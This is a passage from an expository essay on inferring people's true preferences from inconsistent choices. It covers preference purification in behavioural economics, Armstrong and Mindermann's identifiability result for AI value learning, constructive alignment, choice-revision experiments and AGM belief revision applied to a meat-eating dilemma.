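Their main argument would apply even to a perfect reasoner. They imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the counter displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, an enormous memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But unless there is a correct formula for weighing health against pleasure, this knowledge may not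 tell him which option is better overall. He still feels drawn to the more prominent one, as Joe does, so his choices can depend on the display without breaking any rule of reasoning.

A defender of purification could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up any preference he lacked, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and colleagues reply that we may have no way of knowing which preference he would make up, and that it would hardly count as one Joe already had.

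The disease problem supports this argument less well than the cafeteria does. SuperReasoner would see immediately that saving 200 people means that 400 die, so reading either version would bring the other to mind. This might cancel the effect of the wording. But he would then need some other reason to choose, because the equivalence of the two versions favours neither the safe programme nor the gamble. If he cannot rank a certain rescue of 200 people against a one-third chance of rescuing everyone, perfect reasoning would not help him choose.

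Infante and colleagues accept some uses of a corrected model. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. They call this regularisation, and they would accept a doctor using the prospect-theory method in the same way. Regularisation seems the right description of many repairs. It also makes clear that the doctor's choice of model helps determine the patient's treatment. Claiming to have found the patient's true preferences would hide this.

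### Can purification do without the inner agent?

Hausman replied in a published comment that we can judge what would make a person better off without supposing that a rational agent inside her has weighed everything up. His example is a person who cares about her health and appearance and deeply regrets her occasional sugar binges. Health and appearance evidently matter more to her than the pleasure of sweets, so she would be better off with fruit.

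In response, *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds detail to Joe's life. Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a time to be spontaneous. In the cafeteria, he chooses the cake. Later, no longer hungry, he looks at his waistline in the mirror and regrets his choice. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he had to eat fruit. Anyone who calls the cake a mistake has to decide that Joe's view at the mirror is his true one. Asking him which situation best represents his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

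Hausman's example is convincing because he gives only evidence in favour of fruit. If the woman in it regretted her binges even when hungry and looking at a cake, there would be a strong case for calling them mistakes. Joe's regrets, however, point both ways. Regret is even less useful in the disease problem because it probably depends on the outcome. A woman who gambles and loses all 600 people will probably wish she had chosen the safe programme, while one who chose the safe programme may think of the 400 who died and wish she had gambled.

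Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that researchers have had great trouble finding an unbiased way to ask. For some pairs of options, people choose one but put a higher price on the other when asked to value each separately, and neither way of asking is obviously biased.

A later defence of purification replaces the inner agent with structural rationality, which means that a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. Her purified preferences are those she would have if all her attitudes fitted together but otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones. These coherent preferences don't need to exist inside her already, just as we can describe how a messy room would look if it were tidy.

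This answers the psychological objection, but there may again be more than one smallest change. Suppose someone intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and intends to choose cake. She can become coherent with a single change, by dropping either the intention to choose cake or the intention to stay healthy. The defence breaks such ties with widely accepted beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health usually is. That may be sensible advice, but the belief comes from outside her preferences, so the repair is no longer neutral. Nor do such beliefs settle the disease problem, because everyone agrees that saving lives is good and both programmes save 200 lives on average.

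Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains why defenders of purification keep running into difficulty. They may mean that a person already has the purified preferences, or only that she would have them under better conditions. If she already has them, every inconsistent choice goes against her own better judgment, as when a smoker who has resolved to quit lights a cigarette. That poorly describes people who choose the gamble in the disease problem, most of whom probably think it is the right choice. If she would have the preferences only under better conditions, they may not be a guide to what she wants now. Thoma imagines that if she knew everything in every library, she would no longer want to read, which has no bearing on whether she should read today.

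Thoma proposes starting from a person's more basic aims and asking what she would prefer if she reasoned carefully from them. This works well for some frames. If the woman in the disease problem cares only about the average number of survivors, careful reasoning makes her indifferent, and that repair follows from her own aim. But she may want both to be sure of saving somebody and to give everybody a chance, without having decided how much each matters. The wording could then determine her choice without causing a mistake. Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids the criticism made of purification because it can leave such options unranked.

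### Four axioms that cannot all hold

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2022) expresses the problem as four axioms about how a person's choices relate to what is good for her. In the disease problem, the axioms amount to the following.

- Normative individualism: the gamble can be better for her only if she would choose it under at least one wording, and if she would choose it under every wording, it is better.
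- Behavioural context-independence: she chooses the same programme under every wording.
- Normative context-independence: the same programme is better for her under every wording.
- Consumer sovereignty: under each wording, the better programme is the one she chooses.

Traditional economics assumes that choices do not depend on context, and under that assumption the axioms are consistent. If a person switches programmes when the wording changes, the second axiom is false and the last two contradict each other. Either the better programme is always the one she chooses, and so changes with the wording, or it stays the same and at least one of her choices was wrong. Normative individualism does not determine which programme is better, because she chooses each of them under one of the wordings.

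Purification requires the axiom of normative context-independence, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue has little justification when choices depend on context. Although their subtitle describes an impossibility result, they conclude more cautiously that it "might be impossible" to find a general method of inferring true preferences from incoherent ones. The axioms certainly contradict each other, but that doesn't rule out inferring true preferences in particular cases, and some cases, such as that of the energy customers, are easy.

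In a later article, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) ask economists to say openly which of these principles they have adopted. They separate the features of an option that influence a person's choice, the features she knows about, and the features that matter for her welfare. Suppose a voter supports a candidate called Smith partly because of his centrist programme, which she knows about and cares about. Smith's supporters have also made him artificially prominent on social media. This influences the voter without her knowledge, and an economist would probably call it irrelevant. But the economist has decided which features are relevant, and the voter might disagree. Similarly, an economist who calls the wording of the disease problem irrelevant has already rejected one of the four repairs.

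Lecouteux and Mitrouchev still want to correct errors, but they warn that deciding in advance what is good for people may violate normative individualism, which they consider the most desirable of the principles. Their alternative, "consumer autonomy", is a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that allows for errors, and they want economists to put more effort into explaining what counts as an error. This is more transparent than purification, but much still depends on the definition of error. Both choices in the disease problem stand unless the definition counts the choice under one wording as an error and not the other.

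### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from biases

An engineer might hope that a machine could avoid these arguments by watching people for long enough. In 2018, the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observation alone is not enough. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. Her biases belong to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. If the planner can be anything, then for every possible reward function there is a planner that would produce exactly the behaviour observed. In the disease problem, all of these explanations fit:

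- She prefers the safe programme, but reading about deaths makes her reckless.
- She prefers the gamble, but reading about lives saved makes her timid.
- She is indifferent and goes along with the wording.
- She cares about the wording itself and makes no mistakes.
- She prefers the gamble when she reads about lives saved and the safe programme when she reads about deaths, but she always chooses the option she likes less.

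The first four explanations correspond to the four repairs. The fifth is absurd, but it predicts her choices just as well. More observations would not help identify the right explanation, because one can extend each of them to cover whatever she does next.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit the evidence equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this does not work here either. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. A program that does this needs only a little more code to describe her as perfectly rational and wanting to do exactly what she does. It needs about as little to describe her as perfectly irrational and wanting the opposite of everything she does, or as wanting nothing at all. These absurd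 explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be. A sensible explanation has to separate the behaviour that expresses her aims from her errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this will probably make it longer.

People understand each other by assuming that others mostly try to get what they want and make familiar kinds of mistakes. These assumptions may be true, but the theorem shows that they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour they are used to interpret. Asking the woman what she really wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone has to decide when to believe it. The assumptions also do not settle the disease problem. They rule out the fifth explanation, since people rarely choose what they like least, but they leave open explanations based on recklessness and on timidity, because both are common failings.

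The essay *Do I contradict myself?* adds that behaviour alone cannot even show whether a person is inconsistent. Its author's favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods, and might remove some very bad ones, but he does not want to stop having them. An AI that gave him one permanent favourite film would be correcting something he wants to keep. An AI that knows only a person's choices, and not their meta-preferences, cannot tell whether its repair is neutral.

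### When the system helps to form the preference

So far, the AI has only observed the woman, but it may also have written the question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people partly form their preferences by answering questions, making choices and using technology, rather than simply reporting preferences they already have. On this view, someone who has never thought about the disease problem may have no preference between the programmes until she reads about them, and the wording helps to create the preference she reports.

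Kanwal and Tran represent this with a step-by-step model that tracks the state of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs. The next state of all three depends on their present state, on what the AI does and on how it presents information and frames options. The wording of a question therefore affects her later preferences. Kanwal and Tran want the AI to improve her well-being, as best it can estimate it, while respecting five limits on its influence.

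- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict among her short-term wants, her goals and her deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not look back on what happened with too much dissatisfaction.
- Bounded influence: it should not change her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
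- Empowerment under uncertainty: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her future options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, but in their model the limits constrain the AI, and the user need not hold them as preferences. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, so nobody yet knows whether a system could measure these limits well enough to obey them.

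An AI that can change what people want must be kept from making them easy to please. Reflective endorsement cannot do this alone, because it relies on a person's final preferences, which the AI has already influenced. With enough influence, the AI could win her approval for almost anything. To prevent this, the limit on influence caps how far her preferences can differ, both at each step and over the whole period, from those she would have developed under some other policy, called the baseline.

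Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the measure of difference and the size of both caps, and they say that these are partly moral choices. They suggest that the baseline might often be minimal intervention, but that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. They accept that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

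In the disease problem, it is not even clear what leaving her alone would mean. The AI has to describe the programmes somehow, and the rule about factual beliefs allows either wording because both are accurate. If the baseline wording is "200 people will be saved", talking about deaths influences her towards the gamble. If it is "400 people will die", talking about lives saved influences her towards the safe programme. Saying that 200 will live and 400 will die is a third wording, which may also shape her preference. Someone has to choose a baseline before the AI can measure how far it has moved her.

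## Experiments in which people revise their own inconsistent choices

All the repairs so far require someone else to choose among the possible reconstructions of a person's preferences, but she could also choose for herself. If people who saw their own inconsistencies all repaired them in the same way, an AI that made the same repair could reasonably treat it as theirs. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them where their choices conflict and letting them choose again.

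### Savage and Allais

In Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage some choices between gambles. Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle, an axiom of his own theory of rational choice. Under this principle, people should ignore any outcome they would get whichever option they chose.

A draw from 100 tickets can settle each gamble in the Allais paradox described earlier. On 89 of the tickets, both options pay $500,000 in the first problem and nothing in the second. On the other 11, the two problems are identical. Anyone who ignores the 89 tickets will therefore choose the safer option in both problems or the riskier option in both. Savage reconsidered, reversed his preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais maintained that the original pattern, safer in the first problem and riskier in the second, was reasonable.

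In 1974, Tversky and another psychologist, Paul Slovic, tested whether ordinary people would agree with Savage or Allais. Their 29 participants answered hypothetical problems of this kind, read an argument for the side they had not taken, and answered again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle.

The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück, who played for real money. At first, 87 people respected the principle and 60 broke it. The 60 then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to respecting the principle. The 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to breaking it, 31 in the way that Allais defends. The number of people breaking the principle therefore rose from 60 to 61.

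The type of violation changed more than the total number. Before reading the arguments, about as many people broke the principle in Allais's way as in the opposite way, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 broke it in his way and 11 in the opposite way. Reflection seems to have corrected some careless choices, but it also led people who had been consistent to break the principle for a reason. Each participant read only the argument against their own choices, so the experiment does not show what people would decide after a full debate. In related work, however, Kruse found that people who read both arguments were about as likely to switch as those who read only one.

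### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

People may feel pressure to agree with an experimenter's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by asking people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any gambles. Someone who later changed a choice to fit a rule would then be following a rule she had already said she wanted to follow. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six rules, including transitivity and independence, the axiom that the usual choices in the Allais paradox violate.

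- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A when only A and B are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Dominance: choose the gamble that gives the better chance of winning more than any given sum.

- Branch independence: if two gambles share an outcome, replacing it in both with another shared outcome should not change your choice.
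- Consistency: make the same choice when the same options come up again.

In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision might determine their pay. If someone endorsed transitivity and later chose A over B and B over C, she could automatically receive A instead of C. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of every rule, which they called a control axiom, to catch people who would agree to anything. After the same two choices, the reversed version of transitivity would select C over A. On average, about 85 per cent of participants endorsed the standard rules and about 10 per cent endorsed the reversed ones.

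In the second stage, participants made 33 choices among gambles with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked gambles that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Endorsing a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third stage, each participant saw every conflict between her choices and a rule she had endorsed. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts with standard rules, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent. In the 124 conflicts with reversed rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule only 20 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 35 per cent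 of the time.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
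| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person would not stand by it once she understood the rule and what it implied. By that definition, they count the 47 per cent as mistaken choices and the 13 per cent as mistaken endorsements. They suspect many people left conflicts in place because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts in place at their first chance to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

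Their follow-up gave the rules less support. It tested only independence, with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with the rule, and in the same share of conflicts with its reverse. Participants with above-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices, while those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop it. If breaking independence were simply a lapse in reasoning, one would expect better reasoners to be more likely to correct it.

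### Which rules people treat as binding

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, got the same figures when they reran the original analysis but objected to its statistics. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled the six rules and treated each conflict as a separate piece of evidence. A participant with ten conflicts therefore counted ten times as much as one with a single conflict, and dominance alone supplied 194 of the 468 conflicts. Bayle and colleagues adjusted for this and examined each rule separately. They found that participants were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its reverse for only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

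That does not mean people reject the other four rules. Participants changed their choices to fit consistency more often than to fit any other rule, but so few had endorsed its reverse that only seven conflicts with the reverse were available for comparison. The evidence against independence and dominance is stronger, because participants changed their choices in only about a third of the conflicts with those two rules.

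Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people stand by their violations of independence. They may reject the rule, as Allais did, or they may find it too complicated to see that they have broken it. The data don't show which reason applies. An AI would need to know, because it should leave the choices alone if the person rejects the rule, but a clearer explanation might lead the person to change them if the rule was too complicated.

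Bayle and colleagues ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. It confirmed the original pattern, but with a much smaller effect. Participants who broke the standard rule changed their choices to fit it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The equivalent figures in the Ohio laboratory were 71 and 17 per cent. In the online experiment, 78 per cent endorsed the standard rule, but 51 per cent endorsed its reverse, under which someone who picks A from three options must take B when only A and B are left. It is hard to believe that half the participants wanted this, so some probably did not understand what they were endorsing.

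### Violations with a reason

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought the Ohio design was biased in favor of the rules. A standard rule may look more attractive next to an absurd one, so they left out the reversed rules. They also called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". In Ohio, only people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it could revise their choices. Herweg and colleagues let all participants review every choice that a rule applied to, whether or not they had endorsed or broken it.

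They also used gambles between which people might have a reason to choose inconsistently. In one set of three gambles, a single draw determines what each one pays.

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who wants to avoid regret may choose B over A, because A might give her €5 when B would have given her €14. She may choose C over B, because B might give her €3 when C would have given her €9. But she may also choose A over C, because C has a 40 per cent chance of giving her €9 when A would have given her €24. Her choices form a cycle, and she has a reason for each of them. When earlier researchers offered 100 people the same gambles with smaller prizes, 21 chose this way.

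The main experiment had 237 participants in Bonn and tested four rules. Endorsement was much lower than in Ohio, at 83 per cent for dominance, 68 per cent for transitivity, 54 per cent for consistency and 40 per cent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant in the end endorsed the rule and changed her choices to fit it, and intentional if she in the end rejected the rule and still broke it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

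They also classified the participants, although about 55 per cent did not fit any category clearly. Of those who did, 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent broke rules only by mistake, and 52 per cent intentionally broke at least one. This last group made up less than a quarter of all participants.

"Intentional" may also be too strong for some of these violations. A participant who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing would count as breaking it intentionally, even if she was only tired. Her violation would count as a mistake only if she changed at least one choice. Herweg and colleagues reply that in 29 per cent of intentional violations the participant had changed her mind about the rule by the end, which takes some effort, but in the other 71 per cent she had not.

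Regret does not seem to explain the result either. Another 112 people chose among the same gambles in a format that did not show which prizes went together, so they could not tell when they might regret a choice. Yet the intentional share for transitivity was 83 per cent, compared with 73 per cent in the main experiment. Just over half of the main group violated dominance at least once, but nobody did in the simpler format, which made the better gamble easy to spot. A person who chose the worse gamble in the main experiment may have stood by her choice only because of how the screen presented the gambles.

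### Do people want to be transitive?

The two 2026 papers seem to disagree about transitivity. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people regard their violations of it as mistakes, while Herweg and colleagues found in Bonn that 73 per cent of the clearly classifiable violations were intentional. Part of the gap arises because the Ohio study by Bayle and colleagues counted only people who had endorsed transitivity at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell to 43 per cent.

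The Ohio and Bonn experiments also used different kinds of gambles. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three Ohio tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, with higher average winnings and less risk of a poor result. Anyone who chose in a cycle there had probably not been paying attention, and would be glad to correct the mistake. The Bonn gambles had no option that was so clearly better.

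The papers also made different comparisons. Bayle and colleagues asked whether people were more willing to change their choices for transitivity than for its reverse, and Herweg and colleagues asked whether mistakes outnumbered intentional violations. People could easily prefer transitivity to an absurd rule and still want exceptions to transitivity. The most likely explanation for both results is that people correct careless cycles and often keep those they have a reason for. An AI that treated all cycles as slips would be wrong about many of the cycles people have a reason for. But the Ohio evidence comes from only 41 conflicts, and the new online experiment did not test transitivity.

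### Choices about retirement

The largest changes came in an experiment about investing for retirement. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices that determined how much they could spend each year from the age of 65. For example, a student might choose between a certain $150,000 a year and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. The students saw the same investments in seven formats, such as a two-step gamble and the equivalent one-step gamble.

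When a student's choices differed between two formats, she saw both choices on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both formats or differently. She could then change either choice, both or neither. When her choices formed a cycle, she could rank the options or decline to. The students went through their inconsistencies twice in a session, and 237 of them returned for another session two to four weeks later.

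Among those who returned, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4 per cent of the possible cases to 8.4 per cent, and cycles and other intransitive patterns fell from 38.1 per cent to 5.3 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues also let students revise pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9 per cent of these, compared with 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs, so they were not making changes just because someone asked.

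The one exception involved choices that students sometimes saw alone and sometimes with a greyed-out picture of outcomes that could have happened earlier but did not. According to expected utility theory, these outcomes should make no difference. Students who chose differently in the two cases continued to do so after repeated chances to revise. Some may have thought the outcomes were relevant to how they should choose, much as a person who wants to avoid regret does.

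Benjamin and colleagues interpret the other inconsistencies as mostly mistakes. This is plausible, especially for the students who ranked options themselves to remove a cycle. But students who see the same sort of question many times may guess that the researchers want consistent answers, a risk that Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge for methods like theirs. Asking about pairs that already match does not rule out such guessing, because a student who had guessed this would leave those pairs unchanged. Also, no money depended on the answers.

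### The argument from consensus

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that developers should often align AI with explicit axioms instead of observed behaviour. In their view, people are good at stating rational rules but bad at following them, so an AI that copies their behaviour will copy their errors. They claim that it is easy to find axioms that "meet broad social consensus", with transitivity as their main example, and that people often break these axioms unintentionally because they lose track of their choices.

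The experiments give this argument some support. Most people endorsed transitivity in both Ohio and Bonn, and many revised at least some of their violations. A system that reproduced every careless cycle in their choices would serve them badly. But there is less agreement on other rules. Only 40 per cent endorsed branch independence in Bonn, and many people who understood Savage's argument still preferred Allais's. Most participants were students, which is a narrow sample for a claim about society.

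People can also endorse a rule in general without wanting to follow it every time. Participants in Ohio left more than a third of their conflicts unresolved, keeping both the rule and the choices that broke it. Some were probably tired, but others may have wanted to follow the rule in most cases and make an exception in this one. Neither the general view nor the exception has to be a mistake. An AI that always applied the rule would put a person's general view ahead of her view of the particular case, which she had declined to do herself.

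### Which choice gives way

Even if everyone agreed to follow the rules without exception, they would still have to decide which choices to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck give the example of a participant who chose among three gambles. The black one offered a 20 per cent chance of $10, the grey one a 40 per cent chance of $6 and the white one a 20 per cent chance of $7. She chose black when all three were available, but grey when the only options were black and grey. To follow the rule about irrelevant alternatives, she could switch to grey in the first choice, for a better chance of a smaller prize, or to black in the second, for a smaller chance of a better prize.

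The 47 per cent who changed their choices to fit a rule therefore did not all change them in the same way. Nielsen and Rehbeck count revisions in both directions together, and they do not examine whether people became more or less cautious, because they had picked the gambles to produce violations. In their online experiment, people who wanted to follow independence had to pick from several pairs of choices that all satisfied it. In the retirement experiment, Benjamin and colleagues did estimate the change in caution. They found no sign that students became more or less cautious on average, though the estimate was imprecise. These experiments provide no evidence of a common direction that an AI could adopt for someone who had not yet revised her own choices.

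The way an experiment presents a conflict may also influence how people resolve it. The Ohio diagrams showed some choices under the heading "You chose" and the one that followed from them under "We choose". For transitivity, A over B and B over C appeared under the first heading and A over C under the second. This may have encouraged people to change their choice between A and C, although changing either of the others would also have broken the cycle. Bayle and colleagues noticed a related problem with the original tests of irrelevant alternatives. The same pair of gambles appeared in several tests, so a participant could often remove an inconsistency by changing either one choice or several others. They altered the gambles to prevent this, but even when only two choices conflict, a participant can change either one.

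When a person sees the conflict, understands the rule it breaks and chooses the repair herself, there is good reason to call the resulting preferences her own. This is much harder to say of a method that removes the conflict before she can see it. Rodemann and colleagues approvingly describe a program that skips any question whose answer it can infer by transitivity from the person's earlier answers, so a cycle can never appear.

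The academic in the earlier example prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. If the program asks her about A and B and then about B and C, it infers that she prefers A to C and ranks the full professorship first. If it starts with B and C and then asks about C and A, it ranks the associate professorship first. If it starts with C and A and then asks about A and B, it ranks the assistant professorship first. Even if she endorses transitivity and answers every question truthfully, the order of the questions determines which job the program recommends.

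## Conflicting moral judgments and which to give up first

People's moral judgments can conflict just as their choices can. Suppose a woman who buys bacon every week holds three judgments.

- Equality: equal pains count equally, whoever feels them.
- Suffering: farmed animals suffer pains as bad as severe human ones.
- Permission: it is permissible to buy their meat.

These judgments are consistent by themselves. Then a friend persuades her of the principle that if equal pains count equally and farmed animals suffer such pains, it is wrong to buy their meat. The four claims are inconsistent, but she can restore consistency by giving up any one of them.

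| What she gives up | What she then concludes | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | An animal's pain counts for less than an equal human pain | She has to explain why species matters when nationality does not |
| Suffering | Farmed animals do not suffer as badly as she thought | She loses her main objection to cruel farming |
| Permission | She should stop buying meat | She gives up a food she enjoys and disagrees with most people she knows |
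| The linking principle | She may pay for meat even though equal pains count equally and the animals suffer | She may have to excuse buying goods made by forced labour too |

Unlike the other claims, the claim about pigs' suffering is factual. Giving it up would correct a mistake if she learned that pigs feel much less than she had assumed, but giving it up because she likes bacon would be wishful thinking. Suppose she has read the evidence and still believes the claim.

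### Making room for a new belief

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how to give up beliefs when a new one contradicts them. It is called the AGM model, after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the theory grew partly out of work on changes in legal codes, but people who later applied it to norms had to modify it heavily.

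The model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested treating the set as what she is committed to believing. The set can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it.

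If the shopper added the linking principle before resolving the contradiction, her set of beliefs would contain every sentence in the language, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Nobody could then tell from the set which judgments she started with. To revise her beliefs, she first gives up the negation of the new belief and then adds the new belief. The linking principle amounts to saying that Equality, Suffering and Permission are not all true, so she has to stop believing that they are all true before she can add it.

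If we ignore the logical consequences of the three judgments, she can resolve the conflict by giving up just one, which leaves three possible pairs to keep. The AGM model uses a selection function, which is a rule for picking the best of these pairs. If the rule picks several pairs, she keeps only the judgments they have in common. She gives up Permission if the rule picks only Equality and Suffering, but she gives up all three judgments if it picks all three pairs, because no judgment is in every pair.

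Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that contractions of this kind are exactly those that satisfy six postulates. One of them, called recovery, is meant to prevent unnecessary losses. It requires that if someone gives up a belief and then accepts it again, she gets back everything she lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. She gives up the belief that he is a criminal, so she also has to stop believing that he is a mass murderer. Then she learns that George is a shoplifter, so she believes again that he is a criminal. Recovery now requires her to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

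### Entrenchment

A selection function can be arbitrary. In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed basing it on an entrenchment ordering, which ranks a person's beliefs by how reluctant she should be to give each one up. A belief is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. For example, a scientist should usually give up a single observation before a law of nature. The ordering must satisfy five postulates.

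- Transitivity: if p is at most as entrenched as q, and q is at most as entrenched as r, then p is at most as entrenched as r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p is at most as entrenched as q, because she cannot give up q and keep p.
- Conjunctiveness: "p and q" is at least as entrenched as p, or at least as entrenched as q.
- Minimality: if her beliefs are consistent, the sentences at the bottom of the ordering are exactly those she does not believe.
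- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

Dominance and conjunctiveness imply that "p and q" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q. Together with transitivity, they also imply that, for any two beliefs, either one is more entrenched than the other or both are equally entrenched.

When she gives up p, she keeps another belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Saying "p or q" amounts to saying that q is true even if p is false, so she keeps q if she holds that claim more firmly than she holds p. This rule makes an exception for logical truths, which nobody can give up.

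In the shopper's case, p is the claim that all three judgments are true, which is as entrenched as the weakest of them. "Either all three are true or Equality is true" is equivalent to "Equality is true", so the rule keeps Equality if it is more entrenched than the weakest judgment. The same goes for Suffering and Permission. If one judgment is less entrenched than the other two, the rule removes only that one.

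Suppose Equality is the basis of her morality, she is fairly sure of Suffering, and she believes Permission mainly because everyone around her does. The rule removes Permission, and once she adds the linking principle, it follows that buying meat is wrong. Suppose instead that she is surest of Permission and least attached to Equality, an abstract principle she learned in a philosophy class. The rule then removes Equality, and it follows that equal pains do not count equally. If Suffering were the least entrenched, she would conclude that farmed animals do not suffer such pains, and she would have decided a factual question about animals by how attached she is to her moral views.

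If Equality and Permission tie for last place, the rule removes both. She still believes the animals suffer, but she no longer has a view on whether she may buy bacon.

### Where the ordering comes from

Her ordering determines a unique result, but a further theorem shows that the postulates do little to determine which ordering she should have. Every ordering that satisfies the five postulates produces a contraction that satisfies the six AGM postulates and two more about giving up conjunctions. Conversely, every contraction that satisfies all eight comes from some such ordering. The shopper who gives up Permission and the shopper who gives up Equality are therefore equally rational by the theory's standards. *Belief Revision* describes a common conviction that the choice of which beliefs to reject is "not logically determinate", and notes that an ordering could be taken to reflect personal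 preferences.

An AI cannot infer the ordering from a list of the person's beliefs either. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob expects Smith to vote for it only because he thinks she will do whatever the party does. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't. Two shoppers who share all three judgments could differ in the same way.

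She may not have a complete ordering. Lindström and Rabinowicz dropped the requirement that any two beliefs be comparable, which allows several equally reasonable revisions. This describes an undecided person more accurately, but someone still has to choose one.

The AGM model also favours whichever belief arrives last, because a revision always accepts the new belief. If the shopper had started with Equality, Suffering and the linking principle, and a butcher had then persuaded her of Permission, she would have kept Permission and might have dropped the linking principle. Other versions of the theory avoid this by weighing the new belief against the old ones. Makinson proposed one in which people reject any new belief that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. But the choice of which beliefs to protect may already settle whether she can buy bacon.

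### Revising preferences

The same approach can apply to preferences if the sentences have the form "A is at least as good as B". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed such a model in 1995, and Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson also adapted the theory to preferences in *From Belief Revision to Preference Change* (2009).

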